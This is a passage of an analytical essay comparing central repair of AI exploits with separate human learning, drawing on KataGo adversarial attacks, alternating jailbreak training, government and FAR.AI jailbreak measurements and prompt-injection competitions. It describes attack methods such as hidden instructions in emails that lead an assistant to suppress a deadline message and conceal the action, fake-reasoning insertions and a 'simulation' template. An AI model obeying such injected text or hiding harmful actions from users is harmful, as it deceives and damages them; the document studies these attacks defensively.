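Retraining the main model can take even longer. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks. Each involved new training, many small adjustments that staff tested separately, and checks before release. A weakness that only new weights can fix may have to wait for the next such update. Once an update is ready, a developer can usually release it quickly on its own servers, but it can't update copies that other people have downloaded.

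The harm from an exploit depends on the time before detection as well as on the repair time. If attackers make a attempts a day, each succeeds with probability p, the developer needs D days to notice and R days to deliver a fix, and nothing else changes, the expected number of successes is:

N = a × p × (D + R)

With 1,000 attempts a day and a 5% success rate, attackers succeed 50 times a day. If the developer notices after three days and takes two more to fix the problem, attackers succeed about 250 times. If the developer notices after ten days and takes 19 more, the total is 1,450. A stopgap such as a new system prompt lowers the success rate while the developer works on the full repair, so it can prevent much of the damage even if it works only half the time.

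Whether 250 successes are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. Peng and colleagues argue that rapid repair suits harms that are small or require long interaction with a jailbroken model, because the developer has time to act before the harm adds up. At $20 each, 250 false discounts would cost shops $5,000. If one success could give someone the help he needs to make a biological weapon, even a repair within the hour might come too late.

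Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and it is creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Both measures should shorten the delay between a report and the first response, but they can't help with an exploit that nobody reports. Outsiders also have few ways to check how quickly developers act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model, as part of a system like the one that has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988.

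## Whether a repair covers new variants of the exploit

Anthropic says its new guard classifier for Fable 5 almost always blocks the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier may do less well against techniques that attackers develop once it is in place. RapidResponseBench did not test techniques of that kind.

A variant of an exploit takes a different form but relies on the same weakness. Suppose a customer got 30% off from a model by claiming that the manager had promised it. Next time, he might say that the promise came from head office. If the developer has trained the model to doubt only claims about managers, the customer may well get the discount again.

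The best-documented case is an exploit that researchers found in KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. KataGo's developer and the researchers then tried three kinds of repair, and the researchers trained new attackers against each one. The results are easier to interpret than those for language models, because the outcome of a game shows whether an attack succeeded. A Go program also has no legitimate users whom a stricter defence might inconvenience.

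### How a weak program beat a strong one

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. A player removes an opponent's whole group from the board by filling the last empty point next to it. Much of the skill in Go lies in judging which groups are safe.

A cyclic group is a group of stones that connects to itself in a ring, usually around some of the opponent's stones. In the cyclic attack, the attacking program lets KataGo build a ring around a few of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the danger incorrectly until it can no longer save the ring, and it loses a large group at once.

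KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then tries out possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. By one estimate, KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to beat KataGo by having it repeatedly play a copy of the program. The copy's weights were fixed, so it couldn't learn from its defeats. They compare this to the common practice of deploying models with static weights. The adversary could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it couldn't read the weights. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

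The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 72% when it used 10 million. Yet the adversary plays so badly that it loses to human amateurs.

Wang and colleagues report that human experts learned the attack and consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) say that novices can learn the defence from a simple explanation. They took this as reason to hope that a program as strong as KataGo could learn it too.

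### Training on known positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began the first repair in December 2022 using adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks that have beaten it. KataGo started 0.08% of its practice games from hand-made positions containing cyclic groups. As Go players online found other arrangements that fooled the program, Wu added those, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

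The repair worked against the original adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that in May 2023 a repaired network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against that adversary. A later network never lost to it. But the researchers kept training new adversaries against the repaired networks, and the table shows the results.

| Repaired network | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
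|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic attack, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | The same attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The 27% comes from the researchers' own summary, *Beyond the Board*. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December network to KataGo's training, so the May 2024 network had trained on them. The next adversary still beat it, using a ring of a different size and shape.

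Tseng and colleagues report that retraining the original adversary against a repaired network raised the adversary's win rate from 0% back up to 92%. The retraining used 8% as much compute as the defence. The gift adversary needed 6% as much compute as the network it beat.

The gift attack relies on Go's rule against recreating an earlier position, not on a ring. The adversary sets up an exchange in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't capture one back, because doing so would repeat a position. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids. Months of training on rings hadn't reduced this weakness, though more search largely overcame it.

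The win rates in the table suggest that the repair made the attack harder. The original adversary still beat the unrepaired KataGo most of the time at 10 million visits, whereas the win rate of the adversary that attacked the December network had fallen to 27% at 65,536 visits. The win rates don't form a trend, since the adversaries had different amounts of training and faced different amounts of search.

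### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repair may have been too small, since less than 1% of games were devoted to the weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried a larger one. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself.

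Within each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training against. The final version also beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. But KataGo rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though its opponents used a strategy the researchers call weak and degenerate.

The last adversary in the series then won 42% of its games against the final KataGo, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Training this adversary took 26% as much compute as training KataGo. It won with another ring, this time around a very small group.

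That adversary was trained alongside the defence, which a real attacker might not be able to do. So the researchers also trained one that had never played against any of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, using less than 5% of KataGo's training compute. But at 4,096 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 4%, and further training didn't help. Another adversary, which started from the original cyclic attacker, also failed at high search. The original had taken longer to learn to beat KataGo at low search, but its attack had then quickly carried over to high search.

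These compute shares understate how much compute the attack took relative to repair, because they compare the attack with all of KataGo's training, which must include the years in which it learned to play Go. The repairs themselves took much less compute. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Blocking a known attack takes little compute, but the defender has to block every attack that might come, because the attacker needs only one that the defender hasn't practised against.

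Tseng and colleagues still think it may be possible to fully protect a Go program by training it on a large enough collection of attacks. The obstacle is the resources needed to find that many. They suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate varied attacks, or letting the defending program update itself while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

### A different network

The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly, so it might avoid the problem.

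Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits. With 65,536, it lost 78% of games to a retrained version of the original adversary. With 512, it lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer. That rate is low, but a competent amateur would hardly ever lose to the original adversary.

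So convolution probably isn't the cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues also mention other researchers' hybrid of the two designs, which was more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

### Learning the shape or the idea

A person who has lost a ring can learn from it that a ring needs empty points beside it, as any other group does, and that they should count those points. This lesson applies whatever the ring's shape and however many stones it encloses. Tseng and colleagues found that the differences between their adversaries' rings were subtle to human eyes, and that the rings were about equally easy for a person to defend against. The differences mattered a great deal for the repaired networks, because what they had learned from one kind of ring did not carry over smoothly to the next.

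The researchers conclude that KataGo has failed to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily, even though the feature decides the game in many of its training examples. They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups that works in nearly all its games but fails badly on rings. This explanation remains a hypothesis because they reached it mainly by ruling out the network's design.

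The comparison with people is also uneven, because the adversaries played enormous numbers of games against a frozen copy of their victim, and nobody can do that to a person. If someone could copy an amateur, wipe her memory after each game and search for her blind spots for a year, they would probably find some. The experiments show that people resist this family of attacks well, but this doesn't rule out similar weaknesses in people.

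People don't always learn the general idea either. In the hospital phishing trial, training that helped against one fake email barely helped against another. The cyclic attack is unusually easy to explain because all its variants share a feature that a player can see on the board, whereas two phishing emails may have nothing in common except that both are fake.

### KataGo since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a test of new adversaries against KataGo networks released after May 2024, though the program has continued to improve. KataGo's training website lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that the project released networks based on transformers in mid-2026. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis that runs on KataGo, says these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. It doesn't mention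 circular groups, and the earlier experiment is a reason not to assume that a transformer has fixed that weakness. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the positions that Go programs still struggle with.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a public match with a two-stone handicap, meaning he began each game with two stones already on the board. Some analysts had thought a person might need six stones. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin had spent months studying the program. He lost the first game but won the next two, taking the third by concentrating on territory and avoiding fights.

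Nothing in that account suggests that Shin used a cyclic group, so the match doesn't test the repair. It does show a person adapting to a program that presumably kept the same weights throughout. Shin said KataGo's weakness was that it avoids desperate risks even when it is behind. He also said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently on the same terms, and three games are too few to show whether he could.

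### Alternating attack and defence in language models

A repair might cover new variants of an exploit better or worse in a language model than in a Go program. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about deception and can follow a written explanation of an attack, whereas KataGo had to learn from games. But attackers can write anything to a language model, while an adversary in Go can only place a stone or pass.

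Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, ran a shorter version of the alternating experiment with jailbreaks. They used GPT-4o to extract attack strategies from ten research papers and gave these to an attacking model. For each harmful request, the attacker wrote several disguised versions, analyzed the failures and tried again. The researchers trained it on its successful attempts. They then trained the defending model to refuse the prompts that had worked against it, and included ordinary conversations in the training data so that it stayed useful.

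They tested each stage on 100 harmful requests left out of the training. The attacker had eight tries at each request and succeeded on that request if any try worked.

| Stage | Requests on which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|
| Start | 55% |
| After training the attacker | 73% |
| After retraining the defender | 4% |
| After training the attacker again | 9% |
| After retraining the defender again | 7% |

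The attacker improved throughout. Its success rate against a different defender, which the researchers never retrained, rose from 39% to 57% and then to 60%. The repair therefore caused the drop from 73% to 4%.

The attacker also changed its methods. In the first round, about a quarter of its successful strategies used fiction or role-play. After the repair, that share fell below 5%, and the most common strategies were neutral technical language and indirect or hypothetical questions. For example, one strategy was to discuss chemical structures without mentioning their use. This resembles the change from one kind of ring to another, except that the new methods worked far less often.

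The 7% may not hold against a newly trained attacker, though it looks much better than the results in Go. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had trained on, but a newly trained adversary then won 81% of games. Wang, Qin and colleagues stopped after two rounds and did not train a new attacker against the final defender. They also limited how long the attacker could search in each round.

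The researchers also tried five attacks that were not among the ten papers. Four of these hardly worked even before the repairs. The fifth succeeded every time before the repairs, 96% of the time after the first and 38% after the second. The first repair therefore did very little against this unfamiliar method, although it almost stopped the attacker it was built for. By contrast, the success rate of an attack from one of the ten papers, which hides a harmful request in computer code, fell from 68.5% to zero after a single round of repair.

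The repairs made the defender worse at some tasks. Its score on school maths problems fell from 75% to 68%, and its score for following instructions fell from 60% to 54%. Its mean score across 11 tests of usefulness and knowledge stayed at about 56% because it improved on other tests, including one of coding.

A static test of a repair replays existing attacks, while an adaptive test lets the attacker study the repaired system and design an attack for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that published defences for language models failed against adaptive attacks. A static test alone therefore does not show whether a repair will stop new variants of the exploit.

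### How long it takes an expert

If repairs accumulate, jailbreaking models should take longer, even when it remains possible. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has measured how long its experts take to find universal jailbreaks that get answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the safeguards against helping with biological weapons in two models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert took 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards with an attack that was already public, while breaking the second's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute attributes the progress to extra training, monitoring during conversations, and faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks. It has still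 found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the measure is rough, as the institute's Xander Davies acknowledges. The 10 minutes don't include the work of whoever discovered the public attack, so the figures overstate how much harder discovery became. But Davies (2025) says in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team's attacks grow more sophisticated whenever defences improve. The team that broke the second model may therefore have been more skilled than the one that broke the first, which would make the true increase larger.

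The improvement also covers only part of what models do. Davies's team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but about 10 minutes to get it to help with other harmful requests. Among recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Attackers who have a model's weights can simply remove its safeguards.

More capable models aren't reliably safer. In a competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Davies credits the gains mainly to companies' effort and investment. KataGo is an extreme case, since its skill at Go did not protect it from a very weak player.

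The institute's report covers models released up to October 2025. The nearest measure for 2026 is a dollar estimate from FAR.AI, whose head, Adam Gleave, also worked on both Go studies. FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost differed more than a hundredfold between models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

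Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes how the testers combined publicly known jailbreaks with a few of their own into about 1,500 attacks, which yielded hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the two models. Recombining known jailbreaks therefore still worked on some leading models in July 2026, even though another developer had made progress against such attacks.

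A model that withstood the 1,500 attacks may still have a universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks. The $14,000 is best read as the minimum cost of the methods FAR.AI tried, and someone with a better method might spend less.

### Closing an exploit and raising its price

A developer closes an exploit when no variant of it works, however much effort an attacker spends. If a variant still works but takes longer to find or needs more compute or skill, the developer has made the exploit harder to use without closing it. The result may be the same for most attackers, because they give up.

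The evidence mostly supports the claim that repairs make attacks harder. After the repairs to KataGo, attackers needed new training, and some of their attacks failed once the program searched further. Experts needed hours for attacks that had once taken minutes. Training on past attacks did not remove the weakness in either field when researchers gave a new attacker enough time.

When copies of a model share the same weights, making jailbreaks take longer to find also protects them less than it seems to. The seven hours are the time needed to discover a jailbreak. Once someone publishes it, other people can copy it in minutes until the developer fixes the vulnerability. Similarly, the cyclic attack took a lot of computing to find, but a human expert could then play it without a computer's help.

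Researchers did close one exploit in Go. Before they found the cyclic attack, Wang, Gleave and colleagues had trained an adversary that got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took only 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. They blocked the exploit with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result.

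The rule works against every variant of the exploit because it prevents the program from making the fatal move, whether or not the program recognises the exploit. It hardly affected KataGo's strength. But it left the rest of the program unchanged, and when the researchers trained a new adversary against the patched version, they discovered the cyclic attack. The new adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits.

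Rules like this require a bad action that software can identify without judging anyone's story. A weapons question disguised as chemistry homework involves no such action, so developers have to rely on classifiers and training, which only make the exploit harder. A shop's payment software, by contrast, could refuse any sale below cost. No story would then get a customer a free item, although he might still talk the agent into refunding one he had never bought.

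## One fix for all copies or many separate learners

A shop worker who has learned to spot the banknote swap can use that knowledge with the next customer, but it protects only her own till. A developer's fix protects every copy the developer controls, though it takes longer to arrive and variants of the exploit may get past it. Which prevents more harm depends largely on how often each worker or copy encounters the exploit.

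### A break-even model

The following scenario is an illustration made for this comparison, and no study has tested it. Suppose a million people and a million copies of a model face the same exploit for a year. Each person learns separately and becomes immune after the exploit harms her k times. The copies learn nothing, so every encounter does harm until the developer delivers a fix. The developer needs D reports of failure to notice the exploit, and then R days to repair it. After the fix, a fraction r of attempts still succeeds through variants of the exploit.

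| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of copies, or of people | 1,000,000 |
| λ | Encounters per copy or person per day | varies |
| k | Harms a person suffers before she learns | 1 |
| D | Reported failures the developer needs | 1,000 |
| R | Days from noticing the exploit to the fix | 18 |
| r | Share of attempts that succeed after the fix | 0.01 |
| H | Days in the whole period | 365 |

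The 18 days run from the suspension of Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 to the end of the export controls on 30 June. The value of r comes from Anthropic's claim that its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The other values are round guesses. Some letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.

Together, the copies meet the exploit Nλ times a day, so the fix arrives on day

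T = D/(Nλ) + R

By then each copy has suffered λT harms on average, and variants add rλ(H − T) by the end of the year. Central repair does less harm per copy than separate learning when

D/N + λR + rλ(H − T) < k

The terms on the left are the harm done before the developer notices the exploit, while it works on a fix, and after the fix.

If each copy meets the exploit once every 100 days on average, λ is 0.01. The copies produce 10,000 failures a day, so the developer has its 1,000 reports in under two and a half hours and the fix arrives on day 18.1. The harm per copy is 0.001 + 0.18 + 0.035, or about 0.22. If each copy meets the exploit every day, the harm per copy is 0.001 + 18 + 3.47, or about 21.5.

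| How often each copy or person meets the exploit | Harms per copy with central repair | Harms per separate learner |
|---|---|---|
| Once every 100 days | 0.22 | 1 |
| Once every three weeks | about 1 | 1 |
| Once a week | 3.1 | 1 |
| Once a day | 21.5 | 1 |

Central repair works better than separate learning against rare exploits because most copies get the fix before they meet the exploit. With one encounter every 100 days, about five in six copies are fixed before their first encounter. A separate learner can't avoid being harmed the first time, however well she learns from it. Separate learning works better against a daily exploit, because the learner is safe from the second day on, while the average copy fails 18 times before the fix arrives.

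### Why a large number of copies helps

The developer needs 1,000 reported failures whether it has a thousand copies or a million. With more copies, the failures come in faster and each copy bears a smaller share of them.

For the exploit that each copy meets once every 100 days, a developer with 10,000 copies needs ten days to collect its reports instead of a few hours, and the harm per copy rises from 0.22 to 0.31. With 1,000 copies, collecting the reports takes 100 days. By then the average copy has failed once, so central repair has already done worse than separate learning before the engineers start work.

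A small shop that uses a popular model can therefore benefit from failures at other shops if the exploit works on the model in general. If the exploit works only because of the small shop's own instructions, the shop is in the same position as a developer with one copy, because failures elsewhere won't reveal the problem.

### Changing the assumptions

A faster repair has a limited effect on the break-even point. If the repair took two days, as it did when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, central repair would do better than separate learning against exploits that each copy meets less often than once every 5.6 days. Even an instant repair would do worse against a daily exploit, because variants alone would cause 3.65 harms per copy over the year.

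The value of r is also optimistic, because Anthropic's 99% applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, not to altered versions of it. Peng and colleagues' best defence cut the success of altered attacks by 93.6%, which suggests an r of 0.064. With that value, the break-even point moves to one encounter every 40 days. If half of all attempts still succeeded after the fix, as in some tests of repaired Go programs, each copy would be harmed 1.9 times a year even by an exploit it met only every 100 days.

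Unreported failures delay the fix. If users report one failure in 100, the exploit has to succeed 100,000 times before the developer notices it. For copies that encounter the exploit once every 100 days, the harm per copy then rises to 0.31. If users report only one failure in 1,000, the harm rises to 1.2, and separate learning does less harm.

Attackers can try to keep users from noticing an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails, web pages and code. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An instruction hidden in a marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees nothing wrong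 to report.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its final message gave no sign of it about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. Contestants were trying to hide their attacks, so these figures don't show how much ordinary fraud goes unreported. Hidden attacks are also a problem for separate learners, because they can't learn from losses they don't notice.

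Some of the reports can come from testers rather than victims. The organisers of this competition gave each participating developer the attacks on its models, so the developer could start working on a fix before anyone had used those attacks on a real user.

The model's most generous assumption is that a person becomes immune after one harm. If a share s of later attempts still succeeds, she suffers k + s(λH − k) harms over the year. For a daily exploit, this equals the 21.5 harms under central repair when s is 5.6%. If s is above about 6%, central repair results in fewer harms at every frequency in the model.

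People in the field trials did not come close to 6%. Phishing training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5%, and the most effective series of fraud warnings reduced repeat victimization by 22.4%. But people may do much better against an exact repeat, which neither trial measured. Everyday experience suggests they can, and the case for separate learning against frequent exploits depends on that ability.

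Forgetting matters less. If a person forgot the lesson every four months, about as fast as security quiz scores fell in some studies, a daily exploit would harm them about three times a year, still far fewer than 21.5.

### Harms too grave to learn from

Counting harms also means assuming that people survive them. If a million people learn separately, each suffers a first harm, for a million in total, while central repair begins after 1,000 harms. If each harm is a death, both numbers are far too high.

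In *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016) simulated a population of 100 agents that repeatedly chose among ten options, such as foods, with rewards of 0 to 20. Up to seven options were dangerous, and choosing one killed the agent half the time. All agents could learn by trial and error. Over the generations, they could also evolve inborn preferences, the habit of learning from another agent's choices, or the ability to pass on what they had learned to their offspring.

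Agents reliably evolved inborn avoidance, which helped them survive but made them less efficient at finding food. Learning from others also generally came to dominate, especially when rewards kept changing. An agent that died could not use what it had learned, but an agent watching it recorded the fatal option as worth −1,000. Central repair can similarly protect other copies of a model when a developer learns from one copy's failure.

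The simulation favours learning from others, because observers copied information without error or penalty. It also favours inborn avoidance, because the dangerous options stayed the same in the main runs. The result therefore applies best to dangers that developers can name in advance, such as help with biological weapons. A safeguard trained into a model before release resembles inborn avoidance, with false alarms in place of the lost food.

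### Failures that happen together

The break-even model counts average harm and ignores how the harm is spread out. Suppose that a new trick has a 1% chance of working on each of a million targets. On average it works on 10,000 of them, however the targets are related. The spread around that average, measured by the standard deviation, is

√(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

where p is the 1% chance and ρ is the correlation between any two targets. If the targets fail independently, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 100, so the number of victims will almost certainly be close to 10,000. If all the targets fail or hold out together, ρ is 1. Then there is a 99% chance that nobody is harmed and a 1% chance that a million are. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of about 31,000.

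A bank that can refund 10,000 customers may not be able to refund a million. But when a failure hits many copies at once, the developer gets its 1,000 reports almost immediately, while a trick that works on a few scattered people can go unnoticed for years.

Copies of one model are not perfectly correlated, because their outputs vary at random and their contexts differ. Different models are also partly correlated, so a company can't remove the risk simply by using several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, with questions that had more options, they agreed 42%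 of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models were more likely to make the same errors if they came from the same developer or shared a basic design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and design. A company that buys the two best models from different developers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each firm ranked applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so shared error can't account for the whole difference.

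This study didn't give people the same questions, and people share misconceptions too. For a human comparison, Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that different language models respond to creative tasks much more alike than people do. That fits the idea that people vary more, but creative tasks are very different from resisting fraud. The phishing trial shows that people also share weaknesses, since about 31% of the control group clicked on the vacation email and only 1.6% on the account reset.

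Separate learning can create variety. According to *How a well-adapted immune system is organized*, a 2014 mathematical study, two organisms facing the same range of pathogens should end up with different sets of immune receptors, even though their protection is about equally broad. *Generation of Individual Diversity* argues that differences between individuals help a population survive infections. Copies of a model that keep their own notes might diverge in a similar way, but they would still share any weakness in the weights.

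### Rehearsing on one copy

An attacker can use one copy of a model to prepare an attack on another. In the earlier calculation of repeated attempts, he made every attempt on his target. If he has his own account with the same developer, he can test attacks there in private and approach the target only when he has one that works.

Dziemian and colleagues' results suggest how much rehearsal helps. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. But at least half of the successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again when the researchers repeated them on the same model. For Opus 4.5, rehearsal would have raised the chance of success on the real target about a hundredfold.

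A real attacker would do worse, because contestants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Someone attacking a shop's ordering assistant would have to guess its instructions and tools. An attacker who rehearses on the developer's own servers also leaves logs, so the developer may spot him before he reaches his target.

A con artist can also rehearse on people, but he learns less about any particular target. If he sends a fake vacation email to 100 employees and 31 click, he can expect roughly 31% of their colleagues to click too, but he won't know whether the finance director will. If the finance department uses a model, he can test the trick on a copy with the same weights.

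An attacker who can't get access to the target model may be able to develop his attack on a different one. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded and tried them against all 13 models in the competition and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded on 44–81% of tries against the other models. But attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

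This asymmetry limits one of the worst forms of rehearsal, which is practising on downloaded weights such as Qwen's. Anyone can do this without leaving logs at a developer, but practising on a weak model seems to reveal little about how to beat a strong one. An attack that beats the strongest model is much more valuable because it will probably work on many others.

An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), showed a similar pattern. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to share weaknesses, and the paper warns of correlated failures across AI systems. Attackers could reuse one attack by changing only the harmful request. It worked for 58% of the forbidden behaviours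 tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those tested on Llama 3.3 70B.

A few people can therefore endanger many systems. In the later competition, a single contestant wrote all the variations of the most widely successful template, in which the contestant told the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel. These minor variations worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

For each model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, as one would expect if the models learned nothing during the competition. If the targets had been people who remembered earlier attempts, the success rate would probably have fallen, unless the attackers had improved just as quickly.

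These percentages describe models from 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, and newer models may resist more of the old attacks. Lower success rates would slow rehearsal, but an attack that took longer to find could still work on every copy.

### Copies that a fix doesn't reach

A developer can't switch off or repair copies that people have downloaded. It can publish a repaired version, but each user has to install it, and an attacker who runs his own copy has no reason to.

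Suppose that a tenth of the copies never get the fix and the exploit reaches each copy every 100 days. Each unrepaired copy then has 3.65 harms over the year, which raises the average across all copies from 0.22 to 0.56. If 23% of copies never get the fix, the average reaches 1, and central repair is no better than separate learning. Nearly all the remaining harm falls on people who use the unrepaired copies, which the average doesn't show.

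The gap can be wider when the unrepaired copies also started out more vulnerable. In Dziemian and colleagues' tests, models with downloadable weights were generally more vulnerable than the leading closed models.

A fix can also miss older versions on the developer's own servers. When Fable 5's new classifier blocks a request, it goes to Claude Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 with its safeguards bypassed. That may be harmless here, because Anthropic considers the behaviour routine defensive work. But if the behaviour had been dangerous, fixing only the newest model would have left attackers with several alternatives, including Kimi K2.7 from another company.

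### Exploits that aren't worth fixing

The break-even model assumes that the developer wants to repair the exploit. A person who loses money to a trick has a reason to learn from it. But when a customer tricks a shop's ordering assistant, the shop loses the money, and the developer may lose nothing unless shops complain or leave.

Suppose that each successful trick costs a shop $20 and the developer bears 1% of the loss, for example through lost business. If each copy encounters the exploit once every 100 days, a fix prevents about 3.4 million successful tricks a year, saving the shops $69 million and the developer $690,000. If each copy encounters it once every 10,000 days, the fix saves the shops about $670,000 and the developer less than $7,000, which may not cover the engineers' time. Central repair has its greatest relative advantage over separate learning when exploits are rare, but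 a developer also has the least reason to fix rare exploits.

False alarms are another drawback for the developer, since they annoy customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic accepted more of them to repair the Fable 5 bypass, which it considered minor, but it also needed the government to lift the export controls. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a developer handles a minor exploit when no government steps in.

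Some well-known attacks have kept working for a long time. In the 2025 agent competition, contestants often fooled models by inserting text that looked like the model's own reasoning. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, this method had the highest success rate of 27 strategies, at 4.3%. Promising rewards and threatening punishments came third, although researchers had already discussed such tricks widely. The success rates don't show whether developers tried to stop these methods and failed, or had more urgent problems.

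People don't always have a strong incentive to learn either. An employee who clicks on a phishing link usually puts the employer's money at risk, which may be one reason so many hospital staff closed the training page within ten seconds.

### Inherited and learned defences in biology

Evolutionary biologists have studied a similar choice between defences that organisms inherit and defences they learn. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises one answer, given by Stephens in 1991, that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one. An animal benefits from learning which berries are poisonous if they differ from the ones its parents knew but stay the same throughout its life. If the poisonous berries never change, the animal can inherit the right preference. If they change every day, whatever it learns is soon out of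 date.

Later work broadly supports this. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated 1,000 individuals with tiny neural networks that predicted the quality of food. The more time individuals spent learning, the less they had for eating. Learning was less likely to evolve when the environment was nearly constant or when lives were short. The environment never changed during an individual's life, so this simulation doesn't test whether learning fails when change is too fast.

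*Origins of Knowledge* reviews experiments in which Dunlap and Stephens kept fruit flies for dozens of generations in conditions where a colour or an odour signalled a bad taste. The reliability of those signals affected what later generations could learn, so the theory has some experimental support, at least in flies. But Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) warn in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that direct tests are difficult and that models define change differently.

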